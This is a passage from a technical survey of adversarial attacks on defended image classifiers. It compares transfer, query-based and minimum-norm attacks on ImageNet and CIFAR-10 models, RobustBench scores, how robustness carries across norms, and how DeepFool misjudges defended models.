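The most extensive of these tests on ImageNet is also by Djilani and colleagues. They first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Nine of their 13 attacks rely entirely on transfer from one ordinary surrogate. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with the target's scores, while Square uses only the scores. SignFlip uses only the target's labels, and shrinks an ℓ∞ perturbation while randomly reversing the signs of some entries.

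The table gives success rates for some of the attacks. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the intermediate networks this produces.

| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | Trained, 4/255 | Trained, 8/255 | Trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
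| TI-FGSM | 43.6% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |
| SignFlip | not tabulated | 4.3% | not tabulated | not tabulated |
| Square | not tabulated | 16.1% | not tabulated | not tabulated |

Some of the small percentages differ between the paper's tables. For example, LGV's success rate on the adversarially trained network is 1.3% in one table and 2.9% in another. These differences don't affect the main result that no attack exceeded 17% on that network at 4/255.

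AutoAttack, the white-box ensemble, succeeded on 43.8% of images against the trained network, which means that many images still had adversarial examples within the budget. The surrogate-based attacks found few of them. BASES succeeded on about one-fifteenth as many images as AutoAttack, and TREMBA on about one-twelfth. Square succeeded on more than a third as many, probably because it doesn't depend on a surrogate that resembles the target.

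More computation helped only a little. Giving TREMBA four times as many search steps raised its success rate from 3.6% to 5.2%. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled BASES's PGD steps on the surrogates without allowing more queries to the target, its success rate fell slightly, to 2.6%. At 16/255, they doubled BASES's queries, which raised its success rate only from 13.8% to 14.1%, while TREMBA's rose from 32.7% to 37.8%.

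At 16/255, four times the usual budget, TREMBA was the only attack in these tables to exceed a 20% success rate on the adversarially trained network. Square's results are harder to interpret because Djilani and colleagues describe its 79% success rate in two ways. In one place it is the rate at 16/255 with twice as many queries, and in another it is the rate before adversarial training reduced it to 16%. The tables for larger budgets omit both Square and SignFlip, so their success rates at those budgets are unclear.

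### Stronger defended models

Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks on nine models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. The three ResNets use standard adversarial training. The ConvNeXt and Swin models are much larger and combine adversarial training with pretraining and heavy data augmentation. The table gives attack success rates at 4/255, where TREMBA and BASES use ordinary surrogates.

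| Target | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.8% | not tabulated | not tabulated | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
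| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L ensemble | 25.5% | not tabulated | not tabulated | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Models that are more robust to AutoAttack are generally more robust to the other attacks. AutoAttack's success was 41% lower on Swin-L than on ResNet-50, and Square's was 46% lower. Improving white-box robustness therefore usually improves black-box robustness.

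The black-box attacks can't rank the four large single models. With 5,000 images, sampling error alone puts a 95% range of about 0.8 percentage points either way around Square's rate of 8.7%, and the four models differ by less than that. The paper's standard deviations are much smaller because they measure only the variation between random seeds on the same images.

None of the black-box attacks outperformed AutoAttack on any model, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking. However, AutoAttack already includes Square with 5,000 queries, so Square with 1,000 was very unlikely to beat it. Only SignFlip and the surrogate-based attacks provide independent evidence, and their low success rates make them a weak test.

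### Robust surrogates

After testing ordinary surrogates against robust targets, Djilani and colleagues tried adversarially trained surrogates. The attacks with a single surrogate used a robust WideResNet-101-2. For BASES and TREMBA, they added Swin-B, the most robust model available that wasn't a target. The table gives success rates at 4/255, first with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones.

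| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.6% / 16.0% | 87.4% / 81.3% | 89.6% / 67.5% | 81.1% / 17.9% |
| Trained ResNet-18 | 1.0% / 12.4% | 2.2% / 2.8% | 4.1% / 10.6% | 2.4% / 12.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% / 9.7% | 1.1% / 1.6% | 1.5% / 4.9% | 1.2% / 12.0% |
| Swin-L | 0.5% / 8.9% | 1.1% / 1.6% | 1.3% / 4.4% | 1.26% / 12.55% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L ensemble | 2.0% / 7.6% | 2.6% / 4.9% | 2.9% / 5.3% | 4.8% / 11.8% |

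On Swin-L, BASES became ten times as successful and reached almost half of AutoAttack's rate. MI-FGSM reached 8.9% with only the WideResNet, which has a very different architecture, so most of the improvement probably doesn't require a model as similar to the target as Swin-B, a smaller version with the same kind of training.

Robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points, averaged over 11 attacks and the four defended targets, but lowered it by about 35 points against the ordinary ResNet-50. That drop agrees with the poor transfer from TRADES to an ordinary network in the 2020 benchmark. Djilani and colleagues also report that in BlackboxBench, with 59 attacks, transfer was better when surrogate and target had the same kind of training.

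Gradient similarity helps explain this. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed. Adversarially trained networks also rely less on fine detail, so a perturbation that exploits an ordinary surrogate's reliance on it may have little effect on them.

LGV improved the least of the attacks in the table because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. The ten networks that Djilani and colleagues collected from this training had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ghost only randomly varies the strength of the surrogate's skip connections. Its networks kept an average accuracy of 51.5% under AutoAttack, and its success on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%.

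An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has had adversarial training. BASES could in principle adapt to an unknown target if its surrogates included both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because it searches over the weights assigned to them. In this test, its low success on the ordinary ResNet-50 suggests that the robust set contained no ordinary networks.

### An ensemble with an ordinary member

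The ensemble in the last row mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy without losing much robustness. AutoAttack succeeded on fewer images against it than against any other model tested. But BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.8% of images, almost four times its rate on Swin-L and more than its rate on the much older adversarially trained ResNet-50.

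Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks using ordinary surrogates exploit the ensemble's ordinary member. Their results support this, because with robust surrogates, BASES and MI-FGSM did slightly worse on the ensemble than on Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L. The ensemble's extra vulnerability therefore depends on the attacker using ordinary surrogates.

Their tables only partly support their further claim that the pattern persists at larger budgets. At 16/255, BASES succeeded on 10.1% of images against the ensemble, 4.8% against Swin-L, and 13.8% against the trained ResNet-50. The ensemble was therefore still weaker than the large single models, but no longer weaker than the ResNet-50.

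### Resistance to transfer without robustness

A low transfer rate is poor evidence that a model is robust. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Their transfer attack used ten normally trained surrogates, and their Square attack used up to 500 queries.

| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | Square |
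|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Ordinary, tuned against both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but halved accuracy under the Square attack. The change made the network less like the surrogates but did not move its decision boundary farther from the images. Of the four networks, only the adversarially trained one did well against both attacks.

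Zimmer and Karame explain the difference by how smooth the loss is. They use an earlier result that the distance to an adversarial example is at least

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

where c is how much the loss must rise to change the label, g is its gradient at the image and σ its largest curvature. The first term is the distance DeepFool would estimate from a linear approximation. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.375. If training reduces ‖g‖ to 1 and σ to 0.1, it rises to 0.8. A smoother network is therefore harder to attack with queries. The bound applies equally to white-box attacks, because it concerns where the boundary is.

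They derive an upper bound on the success rate of transfer attacks that rises when the target is smoother and when its gradients align better with the surrogate's. Adversarially trained networks have more distant decision boundaries and gradients that align poorly with those of ordinary surrogates, which offsets the smoothness that would otherwise make them easy targets. Robust surrogates remove the misalignment, but Zimmer and Karame did not include any, so the 69% in the table may be too optimistic.

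### What success rates leave open about distances

SignFlip succeeded on under 2% of ImageNet images against the large single models, but this is limited evidence for adversarial training because the attack had only 1,000 queries. In the original tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, had a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.057 on an undefended ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, almost four times the budget of 4/255. The median was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, slightly above the budget, and 0.007 after 20,000. A label-only attack limited to 1,000 queries can therefore fail on many images even without a defence. SignFlip was also one of only two attacks whose success rate didn't exceed 40% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

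A success rate at a fixed ℓ∞ budget is also a poor guide to ℓ2 distances, because a perturbation can fit one budget and far exceed the other. The early tests included ℓ2 attacks on adversarially trained networks for small images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump matched or beat the gradient attacks in ℓ2 once it had enough queries, and the Boundary Attack came close to them. Dong and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and a later label-only method, the Evolutionary attack, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that the defences behaved much as they did under score-based attacks. RSE again resisted well because its predictions are random.

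On large images, comparing the distances that label-only attacks reach after a limited number of queries would probably understate the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies 0.1 from an image on an ordinary network and 1 from it on an adversarially trained one. On both networks, HopSkipJump is at a point 10 from the image, its estimate of the boundary's normal has a cosine of 0.065 with the true normal, and it jumps a distance of 10 along that estimate. A binary search back toward the image then brings it to a distance of 1.9 on the ordinary network and 8.6 on the trained one. These measured distances differ by a factor of 4.6, although the true distances differ by a factor of 10.

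## Minimal perturbations of adversarially trained models under four norms (2020 onward)

White-box attacks give tighter upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary than label-only attacks with few queries, so researchers use them to measure how much adversarial training helps. But most published scores come from a single perturbation budget in a single norm.

### RobustBench and its best scores

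RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, runs AutoAttack on every model at one fixed budget per norm. It covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not ℓ1 or ℓ0. It accepts only some kinds of model, because a standard attack doesn't estimate robustness well for the others. It also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, which may find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of all 186 models in the ranking as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

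| Dataset and budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under a weaker attack. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so it may be missing better defences.

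All four of the best models use *MeanSparse* (2024), an addition to networks that have already had adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces any feature value within α standard deviations of the feature's average with that average. If the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and α is 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. This removes small fluctuations that a perturbation could exploit. But the constant output within this band can mask gradients, so attacks adapted to MeanSparse are an especially useful check on these scores.

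The robust models in the ranking are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average gap is 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for all 30 models.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation of each image instead of using a single budget. They tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and 10 on ImageNet (I1 to I10), using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Their pool contains FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, the related ℓ2 attack PDGD, and a new attack, APGD_min. They also aimed each attack at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and reran most attacks from five random starts. The shortest perturbation that any attack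 found for each image defines the paper's "attack frontier".

APGD_min turns the fixed-budget attack APGD into a minimum-norm attack, so a single run replaces the search over ε. It sets the initial radius using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. After each step, it shrinks or enlarges the radius, as DDN and FMN do, and changes the step size in proportion.

Running the whole pool takes too many queries for routine tests, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image in total. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would most raise the average optimality score from AttackBench per extra query. If 100 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.5 points and 400 queries for a new attack would raise it by 1.6, the procedure picks the first, because it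 gains 0.005 points per query and the second gains 0.004.

DDN ranked first for ℓ2 in AttackBench but received no queries in the ℓ2 ensembles. An attack improves an ensemble only on images where it finds a shorter perturbation than all the other members do, so even the best single attack can be redundant.

They built the ensembles from 17 of the models and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. The table shows the results at 12,000 queries. The second column counts the models on which the ensemble came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack over the whole robustness curve. The last two columns compare robust accuracy at the usual budget, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

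| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as strong at the usual budget | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

In ℓ2, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models, even with 4,000 queries. The largest gap was on I3, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was usually stronger, but on five of the eight models where it was, the margin was only one or two images in 1,000 (0.1 or 0.2 points).

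AutoAttack also used fewer queries in ℓ∞, between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the model, because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the classifier. The ensembles, however, give the whole curve. To compare curves, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets and connect the results with straight lines, so this comparison is approximate.

Every attack in the study's pool is a white-box attack that uses gradients, so the ensembles can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients. As in AttackBench, the frontier is also limited to the best results from the pool. On I6 in ℓ∞, the largest ensemble scored 99.4%, yet AutoAttack fooled the model on at least nine more of the 1,000 images within the usual budget.

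### How protection carries over to other norms

The next table gives the accuracy of seven of the CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at the usual budgets.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C18 | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
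| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C18 keeps about half of its accuracy in ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for, and almost none in ℓ1. Its ℓ2 score is higher than its ℓ∞ score, mainly because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is easier to withstand. C5, an ℓ2-trained model from the same code library, scores 11 points higher than C18 in ℓ2.

A linear example shows how a model can withstand two of these budgets and fail at the third. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6, and the lead depends on 100 of the image's 3,072 values, each with a gradient entry of 0.1. The entries add up to 10, so an ℓ∞ attack can lower the lead by at most 8/255 × 10, or 0.31. The gradient's Euclidean length is 1, so an ℓ2 attack can lower the lead by at most 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Neither attack can change the predicted class, but an ℓ1 attack can, because it can lower the lead by 12 × 0.1,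 or 1.2, twice the original lead.

If the same total of 10 were spread equally over all 3,072 values, the ℓ1 attack could lower the lead by only 0.04. Training on ℓ∞ examples penalises the total but not its concentration in a few values. This agrees with the uneven ℓ2 perturbations that Garaev and colleagues found on their ℓ∞-trained network.

Perturbation distances give a fuller picture than accuracy at one budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (FAB) reports them for networks with ordinary, ℓ∞-adversarial and ℓ2-adversarial training. The table gives the paper's mean sizes for FAB's perturbations, over correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded.

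| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.066 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.170 | 2.24 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.21 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.024 | 0.73 | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 8.05 |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of adversarial training increased the distance in all three norms. Training in ℓ∞ quadrupled the ℓ∞ distance but only doubled the ℓ1 distance. C18's training could still have helped in ℓ1 despite its 4.7%, since a budget of 12 is about twice the average ℓ1 distance of the ℓ∞-trained network in the table.

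On MNIST, ℓ∞ training increased the ℓ∞ distance fivefold but the ℓ2 distance by only 12%, and it reduced the ℓ1 distance by 44%. An attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels would therefore fool this network more easily than the ordinarily trained one.

The training norm doesn't fully determine how well robustness carries over to other norms. All ten ImageNet models were trained in ℓ∞, and two of them, I1 and I2, have similar accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, at 45.2% and 46.0%. But under ℓ1 attacks I1 keeps 8.6% accuracy and I2 keeps 36.0%, and under ℓ2 attacks they keep 6.5% and 27.5%.

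The ℓ0 norm has no standard budget, and its measurements are the least settled. C16, which was trained on images with up to 120 changed pixels, has the largest average ℓ0 distance of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, despite its 0.0% robust accuracy in ℓ∞. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compared a new ℓ0 attack with Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble for attacks on a limited number of pixels. Across all the CIFAR-10 models it tested, only the new attack succeeded on 455 images, and only the ensemble succeeded on 263. On four robust ImageNet models, the counts were 90 and 60. Running both attacks therefore gives lower robust accuracy than running either one alone, and earlier ℓ0 figures were probably too high.

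### Training for several norms at once

C9 trained against three norms together. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ∞ be the sets of perturbations that fit the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training budgets. The goal is then

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂ ∪ Δ∞} L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

so the network should withstand the most damaging perturbation that fits any one of the budgets. Compared with C18, C9 gains 36.6 points in ℓ1, loses 15.5 in ℓ∞ and is about level in ℓ2.

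However, C11 has higher accuracy than C9 at all three budgets, although it was trained only in ℓ2. C8, which was trained only in ℓ1, also matches or beats C9 at all three. The models differ in more than their training norm, so these results don't prove that training for one norm is better, but they do show that joint training is not the only way to get protection in several norms. C9's advantage is in ℓ0, where its average distance is slightly larger than C8's and clearly larger than C11's, although none of them was trained for that norm.

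If an attacker can choose a different norm for each image, a model's accuracy can't exceed its lowest score in the table, which is 35.5% for C9, 43.1% for C11 and 4.7% for C18. It may be lower, because different images can fail in different norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a broader test, MultiRobustBench, which ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. When scored by their worst result over all attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, though this depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were.

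### Why rankings change with the budget

Robust accuracy at one budget is the share of images whose distance to the decision boundary exceeds that budget, regardless of how much. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on one model and 0, 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 on another, where 0 means the model misclassifies the image. At a budget of 0.5, the first model has 80% robust accuracy and the second has 60%. At 0.7, the first has 0% and the second still has 60%, so their robustness curves cross between the two budgets.

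Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of real models whose order reverses at larger perturbation budgets. In ℓ2, C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255.

In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, and in ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is weak evidence about robustness. As the budget approaches zero, the ranking approaches the order of clean accuracy, and at very large budgets nearly every model is close to 0% accuracy, so a few images can change the order. The two crossing pairs are stronger evidence because their gaps at the usual budget are 11 and 9 points.

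Two models can also have similar accuracy at the usual budget but different mean distances to the nearest adversarial example. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool examples with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 2.6 and compared it with the DDN-trained network of Rony and colleagues. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the SuperDeepFool-trained network had 68.1% accuracy and the DDN-trained network had 67.5%. The mean distance measured with SuperDeepFool was about 30% larger for the SuperDeepFool-trained network, at 1.06 compared with 0.81. Its larger training perturbations may explain this difference, since Rony and colleagues capped theirs at 1.0.

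Scionis and colleagues propose a defence index that ranks models without choosing a perturbation budget. They define an imaginary best model by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any compared model achieves. The index is the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area under this best model's curve.

Suppose the distances for three images are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on one model and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on another. A hypothetical best model has the larger distance for each image, so its distances are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, which add up to 2.0. The first model scores 1.8/2.0, or 90%, and the second scores 1.5/2.0, or 75%, even though the second is better on the first image.

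The index divides the area under each model's robustness curve by the same number. That area equals the average distance, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by average distance. Adding another model can change the scores but not the order of the existing models. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, C6 has the highest score, 87.7%, although C4 and C19 have slightly higher accuracy at 8/255. In ℓ2, C9 is just ahead of C19, with 60.4% to 59.5%.

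The index gives all budgets equal weight instead of choosing one. A few images with very large distances can offset many with small ones, which may not suit a user concerned mainly with small perturbations. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curves too.

Comparing curves can also save queries. More queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an older model's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new model without running more queries. This happened in the ℓ∞ comparison of C9 with C6. The result applies only to the measured curves, because the older model's true curve may be lower than its measured one.

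### When DeepFool misjudges a defended model

DeepFool can rank two defended models in the wrong order even when the norm and the images are the same. The table gives mean ℓ2 perturbations for the three MNIST networks from the FAB tests.

| Training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞ | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| ℓ2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |

Measured with DeepFool, the ℓ∞-trained network is the most robust of the three in ℓ2, but FAB finds its decision boundary only half as far away as the ℓ2-trained network's. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ℓ∞-trained network appears to keep 91.6% accuracy under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 57.8% under PGD with 100 starts. FAB reduces its accuracy to 15.6% with one start and 0.2% with 100.

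Overestimates this large can arise where the scores are nearly flat around an image and steep near the boundary, because the small gradient at the image makes DeepFool take a long step. Suppose the lead at distance r along some direction is −tanh(2(r − 1)), which puts the boundary at r = 1. At the original image the lead is 0.96 and its slope is −0.14, so DeepFool takes a step of 6.8. The label has changed at that point, so DeepFool stops there, almost seven times as far from the image as the boundary is.

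Searching back along the same line would find the boundary at 1 in this example. On real networks this helps less, because the direction may also be poor. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added such a search to DeepFool, its perturbations on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks became 15 to 19% shorter, but SuperDeepFool's were still shorter on all three. FAB gains more from its backward steps.

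DeepFool may also fail to find an adversarial example. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, it succeeded on only 93.4% of images, with a median perturbation of 5.31, while ALMA succeeded on all of them, with a median of 1.26. On the same network, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 4.6% of images despite using 90,000 gradients, and FAB's median perturbation was 3.34.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), sort such failures into six kinds:

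- The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it.
- Randomness in the model makes the gradient uninformative.
- The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, unsuccessful image.
- The attack stops too early or uses an unsuitable step size.
- The attack ignores part of the defence.
- The search gets stuck in a region with no adversarial example, often a flat one.

They suggest testing for the last kind simply by running the attack without a distance limit. Images of other classes exist, so an attack that still fails has a problem with its search. DeepFool never has a distance limit, so every image on which it fails is a warning of this problem, unless it reached its step limit.

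DeepFool isn't always less accurate on adversarially trained models, however. On ImageNet, its median perturbation was 3.4 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.31 against 0.09), but only 1.7 times as long on an ℓ2 adversarially trained one (1.36 against 0.80). Lower curvature is a likely reason, because a linear approximation stays accurate over a longer distance when the curvature is low. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature relative to the size of the gradient on CIFAR-10 networks, and found an average of 74 for an ordinary network, 4.3 after DDN training and 1.7 after SuperDeepFool training.

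DeepFool can understate the benefit of adversarial training as well as exaggerate it. On the ImageNet networks, adversarial training increases the measured distance to an adversarial example by a factor of 4.4 with DeepFool and about nine with SuperDeepFool.
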